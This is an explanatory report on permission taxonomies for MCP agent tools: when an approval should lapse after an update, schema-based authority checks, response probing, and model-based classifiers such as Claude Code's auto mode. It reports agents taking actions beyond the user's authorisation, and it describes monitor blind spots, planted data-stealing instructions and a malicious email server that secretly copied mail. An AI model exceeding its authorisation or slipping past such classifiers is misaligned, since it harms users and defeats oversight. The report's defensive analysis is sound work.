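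Giving unclassified tools a medium risk score also makes them look the same as tools that someone has examined and found moderately risky. Ten minutes reading the documentation for an unclassified `sync_contacts` tool might show that it is harmless or that it exports the customer list, whereas re-examining a familiar download tool probably wouldn't change its score. A taxonomy should make "unclassified" a separate category with its own rule, so that maintainers can find these tools and examine them.

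Even a strict rule for unclassified tools helps only when the system recognises that it doesn't know a tool's category. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences, and tested what would happen if a user blocked one category of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in the blocked category. Asking the user whenever the model had low confidence cut this to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model had low confidence in only 3 of the 120 tools, so a rule for unclassified tools would not have applied to most of its mistakes.

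## When a classified tool changes, should its approval lapse?

An approval should lapse when the tool gains authority, such as a new place to send data or a new way to run commands. A host can detect many of these gains by comparing the tool's old and new input schemas. In a trial on real servers, asking for approval again only when this comparison found a gain would have taken about a third as many requests as asking after every change. Current MCP software doesn't seem to compare schemas this way, and the comparison can't detect a change in a tool's behavior if its schema stays the same. Repeating test calls catches some of those changes, but it misses hidden side effects and is unsafe for many tools that send, pay or delete.

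### Four rules

Suppose someone has approved `send_email`, and its developer then publishes a new version. The table shows when a host would ask for approval again under four possible rules. A maintainer could use the same rules to decide when to recheck a tool's category.

| Invented change to `send_email` | Keep every approval | Ask after any change to the definition | Ask if old calls stop working | Ask if authority grows |
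| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Reworded description | Keep | Ask | Keep | Keep |
| New optional `bcc` argument | Keep | Ask | Keep | Ask |
| `subject` becomes required | Keep | Ask | Ask | Keep |
| Secretly copies every email to a stranger, same definition | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

If approvals never lapse, users avoid repeated prompts, but each approval also covers any later changes to the tool. According to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), Cursor used to keep an MCP server configuration approved indefinitely, even after someone had changed it. Since version 1.3, released in July 2025, Cursor has asked users for approval again whenever an entry in the configuration file changes.

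Requiring re-approval after any change is the easiest strict rule to build, because the host only needs to compare two fingerprints. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends re-approval for every version change, and the signed definitions that Bhatt and colleagues propose would have the same effect. But small edits then cause as much work as large ones. In OpenAI's public directory of plugins, a developer can't correct a single tool description without a new review. jbrodriguez discovered this when a small edit failed to appear in ChatGPT (*How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*).

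An update can make a tool riskier even if it is backward compatible, meaning that every old call still works. For example, adding an optional `bcc` argument to `send_email` breaks no old calls but gives the agent a new way to send mail to outsiders. Requiring a subject line breaks some old calls without making the tool riskier. Asking for approval again only after incompatible updates is convenient, since someone has to deal with the broken calls anyway, but it would miss some risky changes and flag some harmless ones.

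ChatGPT's company workspaces combine this rule with a safeguard. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved. If the server's developer adds an optional argument, calls may keep working, but the new argument doesn't take effect until an administrator publishes the update. An incompatible change can make calls fail until then. Administrators on enterprise and education plans see changes to existing tools as a side-by-side comparison, and new tools are off by default. But ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that a tool needs review, so they may first hear of a change from a user whose call has failed.

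Browsers have long used the fourth rule. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, Chrome disables an extension when an update adds a permission serious enough to need a warning, and the extension stays disabled until the user accepts. One permission can also include another. In Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, access to every google.com site includes access to any particular one.

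This can lose developers many users. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes losing that many within a few days of an update, compared with about 700 on an ordinary day. The extension only needed to open two pop-up windows, but the permission also covered the camera, microphone and location. Maddock withdrew the change and made the permission optional. Many of the lost users had probably stopped using the extension long before, so the prompt may have benefited them. Still, the example gives tool developers a reason to request narrow authority, and perhaps also to request everything they might ever need in the first version.

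### What counts as more authority

*SchemaCaps* applies the browser rule to the arguments of MCP tools. It calls an argument authority-bearing if its value can change what the tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs. In `send_email`, the recipient is authority-bearing but the message text isn't, and neither are search filters or page numbers in other tools.

The paper's main example is Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands on a user's machine. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` argument, which selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked. But two shells can interpret the same line differently, so a rule that checks commands written for one shell may fail to stop a dangerous command in another.

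To detect such changes, the host compares the values that each argument could take before and after the update. Leaving an argument out also counts as a value. It stands for the default if the schema states one, and otherwise for "the server decides". The approval survives only if, for every authority-bearing argument,

new values ⊆ old values

where ⊆ means "are all contained in". For `shell`, the two sets are

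old values = {left out}

new values = {left out, `bash`, `powershell`, any other text}

A tool's approval lapses if the new version accepts any input that the old version didn't. Backward compatibility is the reverse test, since it requires the new version to accept every input the old one did. An update that only adds options therefore always passes the compatibility test, however dangerous those options are.

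The server's own statement isn't enough to establish which arguments are authority-bearing, so the rule treats every argument as authority-bearing by default, even one called `limit`. The host's operator can mark individual arguments as harmless to reduce the number of questions. A developer therefore can't exempt a dangerous argument by giving it an innocent name, but the operator can still mark one as harmless by mistake.

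When a server publishes a new version of a tool, the host works through these steps:

1. If the server's identity has changed, suspend the approval and ask.
2. If an annotation has become more alarming, for example because the tool is no longer labelled read-only, suspend and ask.
3. If the input schema is the same, keep the approval.
4. If some arguments depend on each other, as when a tool requires either an ID or a file path, suspend and ask, because checking each argument separately could miss a new combination.
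5. Compare every argument that the operator hasn't marked as harmless. Suspend and ask if an argument is new, accepts more values or has a different default, or if the tool has begun to accept arguments that its schema doesn't list.
6. Otherwise keep the approval and log the decision.

While a tool is suspended, the host hides it from the model. The person can approve the new version, set tighter limits on its arguments, or reject it.

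Because a changed default counts as a gain, the rule would also catch the `create_repository` rollback, as long as the host fetched the older definition before sending the call. Step 3 is more debatable because it ignores descriptions, and a new description can change how an agent uses a tool. *MCP-38* describes a hypothetical attacker who takes over an approved server and adds instructions for stealing data to the description of `read_file`. The approval would not lapse, because the tool's arguments would be the same. A host using this rule needs a separate check for such instructions.

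An approval can also be too broad from the start. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out that a user who approves a file-reading tool to read source code has also approved it to read passwords. The paper proposes that users approve boundaries on a tool's calls instead of the whole tool. If the user had approved `read_file` only for the project folder, the approval wouldn't cover a call outside that folder, even if the tool later changed.

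### How many questions each rule raises

*SchemaCaps* compares the rules on server releases from January 2025 to September 2026. It covers MCP's official reference servers and the 15 most downloaded third-party servers on npm that would run with dummy credentials. The study sampled up to 20 releases of each and obtained tool lists from 604 releases of 39 packages.

The researchers found 1,197 changes to tools' input schemas between successive releases. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those (71%) widened something. Many of the 412 were probably harmless, since the default setting counts every argument. When the researchers judged the arguments by hand, they found at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened an authority-bearing argument. These arguments included a web address in the web-scraping server Firecrawl and a target project in a GitLab server.

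| Rule | Re-approvals of existing tools | Average per week | Compatible widenings kept without asking |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Keep every approval | 0 | 0 | 412 |
| Ask after any change to the definition | 2,004 | 22 | 0 |
| Ask after any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 13 | 0 |
| Ask if authority grows | 645 | 7 | 0 |
| Ask if old calls stop working | 617 | 7 | 412 |

The weekly averages are the totals divided by about 91 weeks. The releases also added 907 new tools, about 10 a week, and each needs a first approval under any of these rules. Under the authority rule, new tools would therefore cause more questions than changed ones.

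The authority and compatibility rules lead to almost the same number of questions, but mostly about different changes. Of the 645 questions under the authority rule, 412 are about updates that the compatibility rule allows without a question. Asking after any change to the definition also covers all of those updates, but 807 of the resulting 2,004 questions are only about a new description or title.

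These totals would apply to someone who used all 39 packages, and most people use far fewer. But the sample left out nearly two thirds of the releases in the period, so someone who installed every release would probably see more questions per package. The questions would also sometimes come in bursts, which the averages don't show. One server added file-path arguments to 37 of its tools, and a host that asked about each tool separately would have shown dozens of nearly identical prompts. A single question that covered all 37 tools and displayed the new arguments would be much easier to answer well.

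The riskier changes were concentrated in a few servers. The paper's name-pattern labeller flagged 84 compatible changes as adding or widening an authority-bearing argument. All 84 came from six third-party servers, and 62 came from just two of those. The sample also wasn't random, so 71% is not an estimate for MCP servers in general.

Relying on the labeller would have cut the re-approvals from 645 to 413, but it misses at least 40% of authority-bearing arguments. That estimate is based on 176 arguments that two of the researchers labelled independently without seeing the labeller's answers, with a third settling their 29 disagreements. The labeller missed an argument called `saveScript`, for example. In a staged test, it also missed a change that widened the range of values for `env`, which selects where a program gets deployed. Avoiding about 230 re-approvals over 21 months doesn't seem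 worth that many misses.

An earlier version of the full rule also missed some changes, keeping the approval after 27 of 330 artificial changes that widened authority. The researchers fixed the two causes, and the current version missed none. However, it also required a new approval after about 46% of the artificial changes that didn't widen authority. The researchers haven't tested the rule with users, and they warn that 645 approval requests in 21 months could still lead people to approve without reading.

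### What current software does

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners. To test the products they could run, they built a server that changed its `read_file` tool during a session. The new version kept the same name and description, but it dropped a restriction on which files the tool could read and added an argument for an outside web address.

| Product | Evidence | What happens when the schema widens |
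| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| MCP's TypeScript and Python development kits | Test and source code | Use the new definition without asking |
| Vercel AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications | Test and source code | The same, unless the programmer turns on a check for changes |
| VS Code | Source code | Keeps the approval |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Loads the new definition; its rules still match the tool's name |
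| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation | Not documented |
| mcp-scan | Test and source code | No warning if the description is the same |

None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asks for approval again when a tool changes. This is more understandable for the development kits, which are parts for building hosts and leave approval to the programmer. According to the source code on Socket, Vercel's optional check covers the description, input schema and title, and the application decides how to handle any difference. The survey didn't include ChatGPT's workspaces.

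MCP could make such checks easier by having servers publish a fingerprint for each tool. A proposal to require this was still open in May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). But a fingerprint only shows that something changed, so the host would still need a rule for when to ask for approval again.

### The same schema, different behaviour

A developer can make a tool more dangerous without changing its schema. In 2025 someone published an email server called `postmark-mcp`, which impersonated the email company Postmark. According to Postmark, the impersonator built up trust over 15 versions before version 1.0.16 began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server. The security company Koi traced this to one added line of code.

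Adding a fixed secret recipient doesn't require a new argument, so a change like this doesn't have to appear in the tool's definition. A host that required approval for every new package version would have prompted the user about version 1.0.16. But it would also have prompted them about each harmless update before that, and nothing in the prompt would have shown that version 1.0.16 was different.

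Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, propose checking what a tool does instead of what its definition states. Their method works like this:

1. When someone first approves a tool, the host generates up to several hundred test calls that fit its input schema, and records the answers.
2. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers.
3. Later, it repeats a random selection of the calls and compares the new answers with the recorded ones. Each pair gets a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).
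4. If the average score is above a limit, the host refuses to use the tool.

The limit allows for the tool's normal variation and for chance:

limit = *s* + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*m*)

Here *s* is the difference between two runs of the unchanged tool, *m* is the number of test calls, and δ is the accepted chance of an error, which Chen and colleagues set at 5%. For a tool that always gives the same answers, the limit is 0.24 with 32 calls and 0.06 with 512. With a single call the limit is 1.36, and since no score can exceed 1, the tool can't fail the check.

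The result also depends on how the host scores a difference. In one test, an altered tool for converting units of mass gave a wrong value in about 65% of its answers, usually in one field out of several. If the host scores any difference as 1, the average score is about 0.65, and 32 calls are enough to reject the tool. If it gives partial credit for the fields that still match, the average is 0.13, so the tool passes with 32 calls and fails with 512. Partial credit works better for tools whose answers normally vary a little.

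### How well response checks work

Chen and colleagues recorded answers from 59 read-only tools on 16 public servers and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. The servers' version numbers never changed, but the answers from seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

| Tools | What changed | Cause |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Three weather tools | Readings and forecasts | New weather data |
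| A tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation | The recommendations, slightly after a day and completely by day 55 | Probably the service behind it |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | The wording of error messages | A reinstallation brought in a different version of a supporting library |

None of these changes seems to call for a new risk label. But they show that a tool's behaviour can change even when its version number stays the same, because the tool may depend on a remote service or other software. Ten of the tools had returned only errors from the start, so a change in their normal behaviour could have gone unnoticed.

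The researchers also tested whether the check protects an agent. They gave the agent 16 tasks that used four servers and replaced the servers with altered copies that sometimes returned wrong values.

| | No check | Partial credit, up to 512 calls | Any difference counts, up to 32 calls |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tasks in which the agent received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
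| Wrong answers the agent received | 93 | 20 | 22 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 | 84 |
| Test calls made | 0 | 126,428 | 8,412 |

The cheaper check did about as well because these tools normally give the same answer to the same call. Both checks' remaining mistakes came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behaviour. One of these tools calculates a property of a matrix that the agent has already stored. Its test calls named matrices that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error, and more calls of that kind wouldn't have revealed the difference.

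The agent got full marks on the benchmark's own measure of success in every condition, including the one without a check. An operator who watches only whether tasks finish could therefore miss this kind of change.

### False alarms and missed changes

The checks never refused an unchanged server in the agent test. But an honest update can also change a tool's answers, and the host can't tell from the difference alone whether the change is a risk. In a further test on 38 read-only tools, Chen and colleagues simulated ordinary updates. The check with partial credit refused all 16 tools whose error messages were reworded. Among tools that ran on the researchers' own machine, it also refused five of the seven whose answers gained a field. After each refusal, someone has to examine the update and record a new set of answers.

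Response checks alone are therefore a poor way to decide when an approval should lapse. They would prompt questions about harmless edits, as would asking after any change to a definition. It would be more sensible to treat a difference in responses as a reason to review the tool, and to suspend its use during the review only if it could do serious harm.

The check also misses small changes. When the researchers altered the answers to one input in 20, it still passed 14 of 22 local tools. Changes are even harder to detect in tools whose answers normally vary a lot. The noisiest weather tool passed even when every answer was wrong, because its normal variation had pushed the limit above the highest possible score. A full check of a weather tool also took about four minutes, compared with less than a second for a local one.

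### Tools that are unsafe to test

Each test call runs the tool. Calling `read_file` 512 times is harmless, but the same number of calls to `send_email` could send 512 emails, and `create_repository` could fill the company's account with empty repositories. Chen and colleagues therefore limit testing to read-only tools and to isolated copies that the host can reset.

Resetting the copy matters because some tools' output depends on earlier calls. The researchers tested a counter that adds one each time an agent calls it. When they reused the same session, the counter had already advanced, so the check rejected the genuine tool every time. With a fresh copy for each round, the check accepted the genuine tool every time and rejected an altered one that counted in twos.

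A company can make a fresh copy of a server it runs itself. For someone else's remote payment service, it would need a test version from the operator, and that version might not run the same code as the live service. Response checks are therefore easiest to use on read-only tools, where a wrong label usually does less damage than on one that makes payments or deletes data.

*TrustShiftProbe* (2026) avoids extra calls by building a baseline from a server's early responses to ordinary work and comparing later responses with it. This could cover tools that are unsafe to test. But it assumes the early responses were honest, and like *ProbeID* it examines only what the tool returns. The fake Postmark tool could have returned the same "email sent" message before and after it began copying emails.

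*MCPShield* (2026) also looks for side effects, including connections to new internet addresses, written files, newly started programs and requests for access keys. A language model scores the changes from 1 to 5, with instructions to give high scores only when the behaviour contradicts the tool's description or has risky side effects. This should cause fewer false alarms than treating every difference as suspicious. The method works best when the server runs on a machine the host can observe, because the host can't see a remote server's files and programs. Even on the user's own machine, a tool could send a secret copy of an email through the usual mail service without connecting to a new address. If `send_email` uses the company's own mail server, a limit on recipients there would stop the copy even if nobody noticed that the tool had changed.

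## Can a language model classify tools and calls as they appear?

A language model can label new tools as fast as they appear. In the largest test so far, people agreed with a model's broad labels about four times in five, but models do worse on some finer categories and on anything a tool's description leaves out. Models can also judge individual calls just before they run. In an Anthropic study, the company's classifier blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6%. The classifier missed far more in an outside test with vague requests, so actions that must never happen still need fixed rules.

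### Labelling a tool and judging a call

A model that labels a tool reads the tool's definition, and sometimes its code, when the tool first appears. The label goes into the taxonomy, where a person can check it before any agent uses the tool, and it applies to every later call. A model that classifies a call does so while the agent waits, based on the arguments and the user's request, and its answer applies only to that call.

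Judging individual calls is useful because the same call can be acceptable in one situation and forbidden in another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that may issue a refund while it has delegated authority to do so, but not after that authority is withdrawn. The tool and its arguments are the same in both cases, so a label on the tool can't distinguish them.

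For the invented agent, the work could divide like this.

| Tool | What a label can settle | What depends on the call |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| `read_file` | It changes nothing | Whether the file holds passwords |
| `search_web` | It sends a query outside the company | Whether the query contains anything confidential |
| `send_email` | It sends messages that nobody can take back | The recipient, the content and whether the user wanted it sent |
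| `run_shell` | Very little | Almost everything |
| `create_repository` | It creates something new | Whether the repository is public |

Classifying each call as it happens avoids outdated labels only if a tool's change is visible in its definition or in the call. For example, an update might let `read_file` follow shortcuts out of the project folder. A model that is given only the file's path is no more likely to detect this change than a maintainer relying on an old label.

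### Stein's labels for 177,436 tools

Stein shows that one-time labelling can scale to the tools on thousands of MCP servers. The study began with 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and Smithery, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to remove entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, which left 19,388. The same model then received each tool's name, description and input schema, along with a summary of the server, and replied with a single number from the CAISI scheme, such as 1.1 for a sensor or 3.4 for a software extension.

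To check the labels, people with graduate degrees in machine learning classified samples of 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers.

| What they had to decide | Agreement with the model | Fleiss's kappa |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| The type of tool within that group, where they agreed on the group | 85% | 0.5 |
| How independently a server can make payments | 83% | 0.42 |
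| Narrow or general purpose | 72% | 0.3 |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The model labelled 50.6% of the tools as perception, 13.4% as reasoning and 36.0% as action. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 40% of the time. Agreement of 81% therefore gives (0.81 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.7.

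The 72% agreement on narrow versus general purpose is much weaker than it looks, because the model called only about 21% of servers general-purpose. If the sample had the same mix, an expert who answered "narrow" every time would have agreed with the model on about 79% of servers. The low kappa also reflects disagreement among the experts, which a better model wouldn't resolve without a clearer definition of "general purpose".

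Since "action" is too broad for a rule, a host would need the finer types. Multiplying the first two agreement rates suggests that people and the model chose the same type for about 69% of tools. Stein also had models match tools to thousands of specific work tasks, and at the finest level GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed less than 70% of the time.

These error rates matter more for permissions than for statistics. If people disputed 19% of the labels across the whole collection, about 34,000 tools would be affected. Some of those mistakes would cancel out in a study of trends, but a host could run a delete tool without anyone's approval if that one tool were labelled "perception".

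### What the labels revealed

The number of public tools grew from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. That growth may not slow soon, because developers increasingly have AI agents write the servers that provide the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. People could hardly keep a taxonomy of public tools current by hand.

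Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over 16 months. On servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

Stein measured use by downloads and could match them to only 3,854 servers. A download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent called its tools. The estimate also counts every tool on a downloaded server equally, so a popular server with many action tools raises the share of action tools even if agents only use it for reading.

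The UK's financial authorities tried the method as an early warning of agents making payments. The model sorted servers on a five-point scale, from no payment functions to making payments directly. The number of servers that could carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The trial also illustrates how a model can help keep classifications current. When an overseer needs a new category, the model can apply it to the whole collection, so nobody has to relabel thousands of tools by hand.

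The study recorded each server only once and did not track later changes. It recorded servers created before October 2025 on the first of that month and newer ones in February 2026, so some labels were already four months old when the collection ended. The study shows that a model can label new tools at scale, but not whether it would detect that an old label had become wrong.

### What a description leaves out

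*MCPSEC*, a system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, labels tools for a more specific risk: whether a tool could pass an outsider's text to the agent's model. Such text might contain planted instructions. MCPSEC sees only each tool's name, description and input schema. It works in three steps:

1. A language model infers where the tool probably gets its data and what it returns.
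2. Ordinary code assembles these guesses into possible routes for outside text, and checks that each route is complete.
3. The language model rates each route on four questions and describes how the risk could arise.

In a test on 177 tools from 20 popular servers, MCPSEC flagged 143. Evaluators from the research team then rated the flagged tools without seeing MCPSEC's ratings, first from the definitions alone and again after reading the source code.

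| Question | Agreement from definitions | Agreement after reading the code |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Does outside text come through intact? | 83.9% | 67.1% |
| Can the output contain free-form text? | 86.7% | 62.9% |
| Does the server filter the text? | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Average of these three | 82.5% | 66.4% |
| Who could have written the text? | 86.7% | Not reassessed |

With the last question included, the average from definitions alone was 83.6%. MCPSEC's answers stayed the same between the two stages, so the drop came from evaluators changing theirs. When they had the same limited information as the model, they had often made the same wrong guesses. A person and a model can therefore agree only because the same description misled both. Stein's 81% has this weakness too, because the study didn't compare the labels with the tools' behaviour.

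MCPSEC flagged 94 of the 95 tools that the researchers confirmed were vulnerable, but it did little to narrow the search. It flagged 143 tools in total, so a maintainer would still have had to check about four fifths of all the tools. For 35 of the flagged tools, the code made the predicted problem implausible.

Reading the code helps, as Shi and colleagues' checker showed for inaccurate descriptions, but the code isn't always available. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the official registry offered a remote address but no package or link to source code.

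### How Claude Code judges calls

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed labels with judgements about individual calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, it handles an action in this order:

1. The user's allow, ask and deny rules apply first.
2. Most read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder run without further review. A built-in list of safe tools covers functions such as searching files.
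3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to MCP tools.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way.

Auto mode sets aside allow rules that would let the agent run almost any code, such as a rule allowing every Python command. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a project's test command, still apply. An administrator can also send nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which adds delay.

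The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or most tool results. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It withholds the results so that instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic also tested a version that received only the actions, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for.

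The classifier can use context to judge each `git push` call separately, whereas a label on the command applies to every call. Pushing code to the team's private repository may be routine, but pushing the same code to a public one may be a leak. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again using step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic measured how each stage affected errors.

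| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases where the agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, among 1,000 simulated attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. A rate of 0.4% means about one false alarm in 250 harmless calls, and the agent can usually continue another way. The 17% miss rate is much less precise because it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

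### People against the classifier

The comparison with people comes from the study of 1,053 paid testers described earlier, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Approving the prompt never ran the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, and its published totals imply these results.

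| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 937 commands (89%), while the testers refused 143 (13.6%). The testers' refusal rate fell as sessions grew longer, but the classifier's block rate stayed flat. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

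The published results don't include the number of harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions. The 89% means little without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The available false-alarm rate, 0.4%, comes from a separate test that Anthropic published earlier, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By November 2026 the default was Claude Sonnet 5, so the two figures may describe different versions of the classifier.

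Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to judge than actions that are harmful only because the user didn't want them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test with deliberately vague requests, found that auto mode missed 81% of actions that went beyond the user's authorisation. The paper attributes the difference from Anthropic's figures to a different workload and doesn't treat it as a contradiction.

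Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

On this evidence, the classifier is a clear improvement for someone who approves nearly every prompt, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may be worse for someone who reads each one carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

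### When the command doesn't show the effect

A judgement about a call can be wrong for the same reason as a label based on a description. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command `make clean`, which normally removes files left over from building a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it could remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

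Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated container without network access and records what changes. A language model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves the changes, the host keeps them. Otherwise, the host restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which a program did unexpected damage and 102 matching tasks in which the program was harmless. They varied what the judging model saw.

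| Information given to the model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks in which it blocked the command |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without seeing the effects, the model could prevent harm only by blocking most of the harmless tasks too. Asking it to predict the effects made it more cautious but no better at recognising harmless programs. When it saw the effects, it could tell most of the pairs apart.

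Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode on the dangerous tasks, and 62.7% ended in harm. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the figure doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic supplies it.

Caper suits commands whose effects stay on one machine, so it wouldn't help with `send_email`.

### Does the classifier share the agent's mistakes?

If the agent and the classifier use similar models, they may misread a situation in the same way. A possible example comes from CARE's tests, where the language model released dangerous commands that the same model had written. In auto mode, one Claude model usually reviews the work of another. Anthropic's published tests don't show how often both make the same mistake.

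Withholding the agent's explanations removes one way for a mistake to spread, but the agent and the classifier may still make the same mistakes, so a host could use a classifier from another developer. For one-time labels, *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) has three language models independently rate each tool's risk from 1 to 5, and sends the tool to a person if the ratings differ by two levels or more. All three models read the same name and description, so a misleading description could fool them all.

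Adding a second model to judge calls can prevent many wrong approvals, but it can also block many legitimate requests for little benefit. Jing and colleagues tested models on 1,215 requests with written access rules, which forbade 448 of them. A small model wrongly approved 261 of the forbidden requests. Requiring a larger model's approval as well cut this to one and blocked only eight of the 656 legitimate requests that the small model had allowed. Adding a specialised safety model after the larger one caught the larger model's only wrong approval but rejected 171 more legitimate requests. A company should therefore test the combination it plans to use, including on legitimate requests.

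### Answers that change with the classifier

Unlike a stored label, which stays the same until someone edits it, a classifier's answers can change when its developer changes the model or the instructions. Auto mode's default model has changed, and Anthropic's documentation lists new block rules added in particular versions of Claude Code. An action that ran last month may therefore not run today, even if the tool and the settings of the company using it are the same.

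These updates also improve the classifier, though they can make some of its answers worse. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in the classifier, Anthropic revised it and had Apollo test it on examples that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Jing and colleagues found similar losses when they changed only how a model had to deliver its decision. One change let 13 more legitimate requests through but rejected two that had succeeded before, including a properly authorised refund. A company tracking only the total would have seen a net gain of 11 and missed the two failures.

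They recommend choosing a fixed set of requests before making any change, then checking that the classifier still blocks the forbidden ones and allows the legitimate ones. For the example agent, the set might include an email to a known customer and the same email after the user has said not to send it. Users can also choose the model for Claude Code's own classifier requests, but that choice doesn't apply where Anthropic's servers do the review. A company that replaces the built-in rules with its own gets more stable instructions but stops receiving updates to the built-in ones.

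### Time and money

Labelling costs little because each label can be reused for many calls. MCPSEC's analysis cost an average of $1.65 per server, or about 19 cents per tool. At that price, labelling all the tools in Stein's collection would cost about $33,000, and labelling a company's 50 tools would cost less than $10. Asking a model one short question per tool should cost far less than MCPSEC's analysis.

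Judging calls costs more because it continues for as long as agents make them. In Wu and colleagues' main test, the approving model cost about 1.7 cents per task, or 1.9 cents when it also received the observed effects. The delay may matter more than the expense. Each decision took about three seconds, so 200 decisions would add around ten minutes to a long task.

Auto mode reduces the cost by letting routine actions skip the classifier and using slower reasoning only for actions that a quick check flags. Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier on its individual and Team plans in August 2026. It still bills for separate classifier requests on Enterprise plans and accounts that pay by usage.

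A smaller model is another option. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared Claude Haiku with RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model that the researchers had trained to decide which permissions a task needs. The smaller model was better at withholding unnecessary permissions, but it removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Claude Haiku. Any savings from using the smaller model would have to outweigh the disruption to those tasks.

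### Explaining a decision afterwards

A classifier's decisions are harder to audit than a list of names, because each decision depends on a conversation and on instructions in ordinary language. Claude Code usually gives only the name of the rule that led to a block, such as "Data Exfiltration".

An auditor can still start by reading the rules in force, which an Anthropic command prints in full, and Claude Code's list of actions that the classifier denied. A company can also automatically record the exact input of each denied action. These records are less helpful when the classifier has approved a harmful action, because they cover only denials. To investigate approvals as well, a company would need to log every call along with the versions of the classifier and its rules.

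The log should also separate refusals from failed reviews. In one of Jing and colleagues' setups, a small model gave no usable answer for at least 117 of 160 requests. The system blocked all of those requests, so a count of blocked actions would have made the model look very cautious. Claude Code shows a different message when a review fails and leaves those cases off its list of denials.

Anthropic recommends a deny rule rather than the classifier for actions that must never run. Like any list of names, deny rules need updating when tools or commands change.

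## Do capability descriptions last longer than lists of tools?

A category such as "can delete data" lasts longer than a list of tool names because it still makes sense when every tool on the list has been replaced. But someone has to decide which tools belong in the category, and those decisions go out of date as quickly as the tools do. Capability descriptions are also little help with a shell or a browser, which can do almost anything. They are most reliable when software enforces them, for example by running a tool under an account that can't delete files. No published study seems to have compared descriptions with lists on tools released after the classification was written.

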